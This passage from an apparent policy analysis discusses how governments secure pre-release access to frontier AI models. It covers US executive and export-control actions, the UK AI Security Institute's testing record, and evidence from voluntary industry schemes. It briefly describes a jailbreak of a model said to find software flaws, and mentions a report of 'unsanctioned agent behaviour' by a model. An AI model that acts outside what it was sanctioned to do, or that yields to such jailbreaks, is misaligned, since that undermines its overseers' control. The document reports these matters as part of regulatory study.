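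Consumer Watchdog, one of the nine groups, gave an explanation for the failure that closely matches Segerson and Miceli's model. Its *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks* attributes the failure to the lack of a privacy law. According to the group, the talks were based on the assumption that Congress would pass one, and without that prospect companies had no incentive to accept meaningful protections. This is the losing side's explanation, but the legislative history fits it. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, writes that the administration released a draft bill in 2015 that would have let the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce the principles. Industry called it a brake on innovation, and consumer groups said that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Nobody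 sponsored or formally introduced it.

The facial recognition talks ended in June 2016. The remaining participants agreed on a best-practices document, while several of the advocates issued their own statements. The threat of legislation disappeared without any repeal, because companies could see that the bill had no supporters in Congress and that a promise from the president could not change that.

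### Hardening through budgets and contracts

American cybersecurity rules developed differently. In 2013 an executive order told NIST to write a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which appeared the next year. A 2014 law gave NIST responsibility for it but kept it voluntary. The government then made it matter without another statute, in steps that Liu sets out:

1. In 2016 officials rearranged the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five main functions. Each agency already had an inspector general who carried out these audits and a chief information officer who answered for the results.
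2. In 2017 a presidential order and a memo from the White House budget office gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework. An agency that did badly risked losing money for its computer systems, and its head was personally responsible.
3. Procurement rules carried the requirements to government contractors, and other companies began to adopt the framework as the usual way to manage cyber risk.
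4. States including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah gave organisations that followed recognised standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

Liu concludes that the framework succeeded where the privacy principles failed because the White House already controlled the agencies' budgets but had no comparable power over Facebook or Google. She thinks the government could use the same method on AI developers, which want federal contracts for both the money and the reputation they bring.

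A government that bought only from developers that shared their models would have an outside sanction that it could aim at one company and apply without waiting for Congress. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the strictest measures applied to the government's own agencies, which could not opt out, while the framework remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. A developer can give up federal sales if its other customers are worth more. About four years passed between the first order and the budget reviews, and developers release many new models in that time. Executive orders and budget memos are also easy to cancel, as Liu points out.

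The state defences against lawsuits may be the more useful precedent. A state could give a similar defence to developers that submit their models for testing, which would reward sharing without requiring anyone to detect or punish a refusal.

### The voluntary review order

In 2026 the US government's testing body had no coercive powers, but one of its departments did, and the president could issue orders. An early draft of what became Executive Order 14409 would have asked developers to submit models for government review 90 days ahead, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that Trump withdrew a version of the order amid concerns that it might make American AI less competitive. The final order, which he signed on 2 June, reduced the period to 30 days. These changes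 would have given developers reason to think that binding rules were becoming less likely.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides how high a model must score on the classified benchmark to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early. In return, the government promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property.

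Under the order, the period runs for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. That may happen well before the public can use it, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as an adviser through the Commerce Department.

The order does not penalise developers that do not take part, and its section on criminal enforcement concerns people who use AI to break into computers. Skadden nonetheless told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advised developers to consider allowing for the review period in their launch plans. Liu reports that some policy groups immediately urged Congress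 to make the review mandatory. The threat of legislation is faint, however, because the administration had just disclaimed compulsory licensing.

The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models. A later clause preserves the authority that other laws give government departments, and another provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer therefore could not rely on the order for protection if a department found a different legal route, as Commerce did ten days later.

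### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without writing a rule for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

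Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as the only way to be sure of complying. The order was about foreign nationals, but it led Anthropic to withdraw products worldwide that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, but its claim that OpenAI's GPT-5.5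 could do the same can be checked.

Lutnick did give a general reason. Reuters obtained the letter and reported, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, that he had cited a risk of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. From this, Anthropic could tell whom the government feared, but not which weakness to repair or how strong its safeguards had to be before the models could return.

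In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations to test the model. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The government imposed its most severe measure yet against a frontier model on a developer that had taken part in voluntary testing.

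The department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he referred to the bureau's assessment of the diversion risks (the risks of reaching the wrong users) that the models "now presented".

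OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 that summer, possibly to avoid similar treatment. But developers also limit releases for their own security reasons, so the restriction is weak evidence of how much the letter to Anthropic had influenced the rest of the industry.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the White House had still not published it in September. Developers therefore saw the government's harshest response before outsiders could read its standards for cooperation.

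### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is in the Commerce Department's regulations and restricts exports that might serve foreign military intelligence.

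Lawyers questioned the scope of these powers. Mayer Brown said that applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them was unprecedented, and that it also created uncertainty for cloud computing companies. Export law developed around goods and technical information that leave the country. A customer abroad who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on a server. If giving an answer counts as exporting the model, many other online services might need to check their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

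On 18 June, members of Congress raised the matter in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They said the action appeared to be "a significant new application" of export control powers, with consequences well beyond one company.

The procedure was also open to question. The 2018 act provides for several departments to identify emerging technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about what the law requires, since the act also lets the Commerce Department notify a company directly. But in a review, officials from other departments might have asked whether a narrower order would be enough.

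These doubts matter to the theory because a sanction of uncertain legality is harder to use again. A developer with a good chance of winning in court may refuse to comply the second time. In the short run, however, uncertainty can give the government more leverage. A company whose main product is offline loses customers every day, and it may make concessions long before a judge could rule.

### Judging the episode by the theory

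The Commerce Department showed that it had a severe sanction and would use it. Ayres and Braithwaite would count that credibility as an asset, but the department's first public move was close to the top of their enforcement pyramid, which rises from persuasion to the harshest sanctions.

Officials could have taken milder steps, such as giving Anthropic a written description of the flaw and a deadline for fixing it. They could also have asked it to disable cyber features or limit Mythos 5 to trusted organisations, which Lutnick allowed two weeks later. Anthropic mentions no earlier request of this kind in its statement. Braithwaite describes inspectors who overlook a first offence but warn the manager that a second will mean shutting down the production line. If the manager confirms that they understand, a later shutdown seems fair. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, which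 suggests that no such conversation had taken place.

The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Baldwin and Black's exception for catastrophic risks might apply. Braithwaite would normally begin with dialogue, even at an unsafe nuclear plant, but he would allow a severe first step for compelling reasons. If officials believed that Russian or Chinese intelligence could exploit Fable 5 within days, waiting for a negotiated repair might have been reckless. But they could have acted at once and still explained their findings to the company afterwards, in a classified briefing that would have protected the details.

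Published standards would also have helped every other developer. Anthropic wrote that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks, and argued that applying a rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry. OpenAI and Google could not tell from the letter whether a model as well protected as Fable 5 would be safe from a similar order, or how to reduce the risk of one.

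The threat of a sanction encourages a developer to share a model only as far as sharing reduces the risk of that sanction. Suppose that withholding a model from testers saves the developer 6, and that a forced recall would cost it 100. If the chance of a recall is 15 per cent when the developer withholds the model and 12 per cent when it shares, withholding adds only 3 to its expected cost, so it has reason to withhold. A 25 per cent chance of a penalty of 30, imposed only on developers that withhold, would add 7.5 and change its decision. If testing made a recall more likely, because officials used the testers' findings as grounds for one, the threat would discourage sharing.

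### Responsiveness or fear

Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June resemble steps back down an enforcement pyramid. A supporter of responsive regulation could say that the government retaliated, Anthropic improved its safeguards, and the government then forgave it.

But tit-for-tat punishes a firm only after it defects, and Anthropic had shared its models and broken no published rule. Its later promises of earlier access and computing power for government tests went beyond repairing the reported flaw. A company that feared another unexplained order would make the same promises, since it could not know which of them would prevent one.

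The two explanations predict different behavior. If Anthropic had learned that sharing models with testers protects it, it should share with any competent testing body and keep doing so after the US government loses interest. If it was afraid, it should do whatever the White House prefers at the time, even at the expense of testing. In September, Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold new models from AISI at the White House's request. That fits fear better, though a company might also comply out of respect for its own government's security concerns.

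CAISI gained some influence from the export controls. Anthropic needed to persuade the Commerce Department that its new safeguards worked, so for those weeks CAISI's tests of them mattered to the company in a way they had not before. This is the clearest American example of a testing body gaining influence from a sanction held by someone else. But CAISI had no say over when Commerce would use that sanction again, so another developer could not count on a good test result to prevent it.

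## What happened to model access in the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

American testers could draw on the powers of another department in their own government, but Britain has little jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies, as TIME pointed out. AISI has therefore depended mainly on the access developers chose to give it. Its record since 2023 is a test of two of the views set out above: that cooperation without sanctions is fragile, and that a friendly posture secures access.

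### A vague promise, 2023 to 2024

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Officials and the companies had agreed on that wording but not on the technical details. According to TIME, nobody knew whether the government would receive the models' weights, a copy to run on secure government computers, or only remote access to a model on the company's own servers. After the developers refused to hand over weights, officials privately conceded they should never have asked for them. They decided keeping the developers friendly mattered more than pressing them, because the AI Safety Institute (AISI) could not do its job without access.

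On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that governments and leading developers would work together to test new models before and after release. The announcement brought in more companies, but it was a statement of intent and created no legal duty.

In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given AISI the early access it expected. Google DeepMind was the main exception. AISI had said in February that pre-deployment testing was under way. Both accounts can be true, since testing could begin with one cooperative developer. AISI's early test of Google's Gemini Ultra did not become public until 2025. Two people told TIME that the test found no significant new risks.

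The missing-sanction argument fits this episode fairly well. Developers had promised access, most were slow to provide it, and AISI could not punish them for the delay. But the promise was so vague that a company could negotiate over it for months without thinking it had broken its word. A law that required only "early or priority access" would have had the same problem.

### More tests, and a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

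By January 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both let AISI test a major model before launch, although there was still no penalty for refusing. The threat of one may have helped, because the Labour Party had promised before the July 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. But no bill had reached Parliament by January, and developers kept sharing models as the delay continued. This is easier to explain if they found the tests useful or wanted good relations with the government.

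AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that AISI, too, wanted to preserve those relations, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He also said AISI would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if its work came to require them.

The next dispute involved Google, the most forthcoming developer in 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information only some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that AISI was among the outside organisations that had tested its Gemini 2.5 models, but the timing of AISI's access remained in dispute. If AISI received the model only after its launch, it could not have warned Google of a dangerous flaw before the public had access.

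Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, so competition is the most likely reason for a late handover, though no one has shown that it was the cause. If it was, the case resembles the earlier example of a contested release, in which a rival's progress makes testing a greater disadvantage. AISI did not publish the dates on which it received models, so outsiders could not settle the matter.

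In the spring of 2026, AISI's access looked better than ever. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. About a week later, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited AISI's tests of the model. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief, a website that carries parliamentary transcripts.

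Westminster Brief also records that another minister went further in May, saying that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. He did not list the companies or models, and AISI could have engaged with a company without receiving its model.

### September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had not evaluated an Anthropic model before its release. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

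The Financial Times, not AISI, broke the news that AISI had not received a model for testing. Ruberry (2026) summarised the report on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writing that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons the same day. In the answer quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but did not say whether AISI had lost access.

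Parliament had struggled to question AISI directly. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, complaining that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. De Zoete wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that month and acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. He added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, and cited the test of Astra as evidence that AISI's relationships still worked.

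On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched that week.

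Once those models were on general sale, AISI could have used them as a customer. But it would have missed the chance to report flaws before launch, and it might not have had access to versions without safeguards. AISI did not have this option with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not sell that model to the public.

### Testing resumes

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed course. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported his assurance that early access would continue.

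Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access is the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph, so the actual gap may have been longer or shorter. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, and Narayan did not say that AISI had since received that model.

Argon was also weak proof, because Google made it and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in December, when AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). OpenAI said that AISI had worked on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*). So at least one of the two companies was again sharing an important model early. Anthropic has made no similar statement about a model released after September.

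### What rests on anonymous sources

De Zoete spoke on the record about the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 and the test of Astra, and Narayan did so about the tests under way in October. The White House request is less well documented. Politico cited an unnamed senior American official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and neither company confirmed the story. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, also anonymously. The story is fairly reliable because officials from both governments gave the same account.

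The Indian Express noted that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan described weeks of work with Washington and the developers "to retain access". The word "retain" let Narayan avoid admitting a loss. Infosecurity Magazine, by contrast, wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States, a broader claim than anything Politico's sources alleged.

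The American official explained the request by saying that the companies were American and that it was the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems inconsistent with that policy. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra first, or the policy was newer and less consistently applied than the official suggested.

### The missing denominator

Nobody outside the government and the companies can work out how often developers have given AISI access to a model when it asked. The table lists cases in which a company, an official or a journalist's source has indicated whether AISI had access to a model before its release.

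| Model | Did AISI have it before release? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Yes | Anonymous sources |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), o1 and GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | The developers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Disputed | Google and its critics |
| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic) | Yes | A British minister |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | AISI's director |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No | AISI's director |
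| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Reportedly not | Anonymous sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Yes, before wider release | A British minister |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | OpenAI |

The list does not show how often companies cooperated, because it leaves out most of the 30 or more models that AISI has tested and any refusals that stayed private. Ministers and companies like to announce successful tests, while the Mythos 5.1 case became known through a newspaper.

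The official total is consistent with very different rates of developer cooperation, because it leaves out refusals and includes tests that took place after release. Suppose that AISI has tested exactly 30 models and that developers refused five other requests. Developers would then have granted 30 of 35 requests, or 86 per cent. But if AISI had asked for all 35 models before release and only 15 had arrived in time, developers would have met its request in 15 of 35 cases, or 43 per cent.

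AISI also chooses what to test. De Zoete wrote that its relationships let it examine models "that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which suggests that it skips models that are smaller advances. If a model is missing from AISI's records, the developer may have refused to share it or AISI may never have requested it. Outsiders could calculate how often developers provide access on time if AISI published which models it requested, when it needed them and when it received them. AISI could publish this without revealing any test results.

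Nor does the total show much about trends, since the government gave much the same figure in October 2025 and in 2026.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg. Possible motives include commercial interest and irritation at a report AISI had recently published on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, the previous version. Either would support the view that a developer will avoid an inconvenient tester when it can do so without penalty.

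Nationality explains who was denied access to Mythos 5.1 much better than the likely result of a test does. Anthropic shared the model with comparable testers in the United States, as ITPro reported, and a company trying to escape scrutiny would hardly have done that. It also withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, including those that had never criticised it.

Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story. CNBC had reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their most powerful models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources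 disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The evidence for American influence is much stronger than the evidence for a commercial motive, but it doesn't prove that an official told Anthropic to leave AISI out on 1 September. The company may have anticipated what the US government wanted.

### A game with three players

Scholz's game has a firm facing one agency, but in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic faced two governments, one of which wanted them to refuse the other access to their models. A penalty for withholding models, the usual remedy for missing sanctions, works differently in that situation.

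In the earlier example of an ordinary release, sharing a model leaves the developer better off by 1. If sharing it would also anger the White House, at an expected loss of 20, the developer would end up with 1 − 20, or −19. It could instead withhold the model and pay any British penalty, or leave Britain and give up a market worth 15 to it.

| British penalty for withholding | Result if it shares | Result if it withholds | Result if it leaves Britain | Developer's choice |
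|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19 | 0 | −15 | withholds |
| 10 | −19 | −10 | −15 | withholds |
| 25 | −19 | −25 | −15 | leaves Britain |

Raising the penalty further has no effect, because a developer can always avoid it by leaving the British market. In this example, Britain can force the developer to provide the model only if the penalty and the value of the British market to the developer both exceed 19. Even then, the developer would bear the losses from a dispute between two governments, and Washington could respond by raising its own penalty.

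If the White House drops its objection, however, the developer no longer loses 20 by sharing, so it gains 1.

A British power to require access might still have helped. The White House made a request, which a company can grant quietly. If British law had required OpenAI and Anthropic to share their models, they could have told American officials that they had no choice. The US government would then have had to issue a formal order or raise the matter with the British government, and it might have decided that a few weeks' head start was not worth an open dispute with an ally. But if it had issued a formal order, the companies would have had to break one country's law or the other's.

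Published accounts mention no penalty for refusing the American request either. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted time to secure American systems first. Yet Anthropic had lost weeks of sales to export controls in June, and both Anthropic and OpenAI knew that Washington could act again. OpenAI had also limited its next model that month at the administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

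This comes close to what Ayres and Braithwaite meant by a benign big gun. A government with severe powers could get what it wanted by asking politely, while AISI could not, despite its friendlier relationship and better-funded testers. The White House used its influence to delay a safety test, and the theory doesn't rule out that kind of use.

### What restored access

British officials credit diplomacy. According to NDTV Profit, The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He gave some of the credit to a gathering that King Charles held for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, where ministers could speak to executives. In his speech, he also mentioned talks at the United Nations in New York. These accounts come from people with an interest in claiming a success, but they are right about where the obstacle was. It was in Washington, and improving AISI's tests would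 not have removed it.

The effect of Burnham's own efforts is less clear. He met Donald Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, and spent the week promoting AISI and a common set of global standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", so agreement with Burnham's larger plan does not explain why the administration changed its mind about AISI.

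The request may also have expired, since it asked the companies only to delay AISI's access until after an American review. Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it, so a review that began in mid-September would have ended by mid-October regardless of the royal gathering. Bloomberg described the October announcement as a reversal of policy, which counts against this explanation, but no one has published the new terms. If AISI still has to wait for American testers to finish, the policy has changed less than news coverage suggested.

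Britain could also offer Washington a second opinion on models that worried both governments, from an institute with a much larger budget than its American counterpart. This is a plausible reason for American officials to want AISI involved, but no published account mentions a bargain. There is also no evidence that Britain promised to be lenient with American companies, although some British politicians were pressing for stricter rules at the time. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* on 23 October that AISI was treading a delicate path as those calls grew louder.

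Goodwill probably mattered at the last step, because even once the White House no longer objected, OpenAI and Anthropic could have withheld their models from AISI without consequences. OpenAI chose not to, and it later supplied a model that produced one of AISI's most alarming cyber results.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The government has since put more money into the kind of work AISI does. According to 10 Downing Street, the autumn Budget included £500 million for a package that covers frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Better testing gives developers more reason to share their models, but it does little to address a future objection from the US government.

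### How the two views fared

People who thought that unenforced cooperation was fragile expected developers to let AISI down, and that happened in 2024 and perhaps with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were less able to explain why access then improved for two years without any prospect of penalties. Their most specific prediction was that developers would hold back the most dangerous models. Mythos 5.1 appears to fit that prediction, but Anthropic had shared the original Mythos and OpenAI shared both versions of Astra, and all three had exceptional hacking abilities.

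Events in September 2026 confirmed that AISI could lose access overnight, as the same people had warned, but for a reason they had mostly not considered. A dangerous model can be withheld from testing even when its developer is happy to have it tested, because the developer's home government most wants to keep powerful models to itself for a while. A law aimed at reluctant companies would not have prevented that.

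The friendly approach, by contrast, explains why testing grew from 2024 to mid-2026 and how quickly at least OpenAI came back. It did not get AISI prompt access in the first months after Bletchley, when British officials were already trying hard to keep developers cooperative. It also did not protect AISI from a dispute between governments, although friendly relations with Washington may have shortened that dispute.

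Officials gave up on getting model weights, AISI left it to the press to reveal that it had missed Mythos 5.1, and ministers avoided saying whether the government had lost any other access. Each choice may have helped to keep a relationship intact, but together they left Parliament with little idea of how often voluntary access failed. Supporters of the approach seldom consider this drawback.

The two views would be easiest to tell apart if AISI asked for a model by a set date, the US government was content to share it, and the developer expected it to do badly in the test. Neither AISI nor any developer has made such a case public.

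## What voluntary schemes in other industries show

Developers that refuse to share a model can usually keep the refusal secret, so outsiders cannot compare them with developers that cooperate. Outsiders can make a better comparison in the American chemical industry, because plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. Researchers have used these reports to check how members behaved.

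### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between the companies. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

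Every member of the association had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes let each company choose its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could have met that requirement by using less office paper. Each year it sent the association its own assessment of its progress, signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

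King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether the programme's members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Most were large, and together they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by how dangerous each one is, because adding up the pounds would have counted a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon, the same as a pound of food colouring. They based the weights on the smallest spill that requires emergency action. This threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored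 each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

King and Lenox measured both a plant's absolute improvement and its improvement relative to similar plants, because an entire industry can become cleaner for reasons unrelated to a voluntary programme. For example, a plant might cut its emissions from 120 weighted units to 100 in a year while similar plants cut theirs from 100 to 80. Its emissions have fallen by a sixth, but they are still 20 units above the norm, so its relative performance has not improved.

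The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest. They tended to work in more polluting parts of the industry, and their plants emitted more than similar plants owned by non-members. From 1990 to 1996, their relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years studied, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. But members improved no faster than they had before, and the faster decline came from companies outside the programme.

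King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to non-members. They also warn that membership can hide a company's carelessness. If careful and careless companies are both members, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a careless company escapes pressure that might have made it improve.

The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The researchers could explain only a small part of the variation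 in companies' progress, because emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". But no company in their data faced sanctions under Responsible Care, so they could not measure the effect of sanctions and relied instead on a comparison with the nuclear industry.

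The programme later became stricter. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. AISI can check compliance independently, but it has to rely on others to apply the pressure.

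### Self-policing under the Clean Air Act

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied voluntary promises made to a regulator with full legal powers. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel treated each such report as the company's commitment to police itself. They examined which plants kept that commitment, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act.

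Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made those commitments under an explicit threat of sanctions. The surveillance result seems to favour a strict regulator, while the threat result seems to favour a gentle one.

Both can be true, because inspections and threats may affect managers differently. A manager who expects an inspection knows that inspectors will find neglect. A manager who promises to reform after a threatening letter may care only about ending the threat, and lose interest once it ends. This would support the claim that threats drive out goodwill. But some companies may commit only when threatened because they never cared much about compliance, in which case the threat brought them into the scheme without changing their attitude. Statistics on inspections and violations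 can't easily separate these explanations, because they don't record what managers were thinking.

Plants with a poor record of compliance were also significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-policing worked least well where it was most needed. Short and Toffel conclude that it "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". The Environmental Protection Agency could inspect plants, issue orders and impose fines throughout the period, so the study compares ways of using sanctions. A regulator that has severe powers but avoids threatening to use them is in a very different position from AISI.

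The result on surveillance may be more useful to testing bodies. If it applies to AI, a developer will take its safety promises more seriously when testers regularly examine its models and those of its rivals. But a testing body that cannot compel access can examine only the models of developers that agree to it.

### Tests of responsive regulation itself

Few researchers have tested Ayres and Braithwaite's theory as a whole. Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), tested two versions, one based on tit-for-tat and the other on restorative justice, in which the people involved in an offence discuss the harm and how to repair it. They measured how businesses thought they and an enforcement agency had reacted to each other throughout an investigation.

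They found little evidence that tit-for-tat took place. Where it did, they found a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour but none that it improved their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative approach improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour.

This is a problem for the friendly approach to AI testing, because a testing body needs developers to give it access to their models. A developer may think well of AISI after months of respectful meetings and still withhold its next model. But the study relied on what firms perceived, and a manager may not notice that an agency has changed its approach. Tit-for-tat was also so rare that the study had few cases in which to look for its effects. A regulator that used it consistently might get better results.

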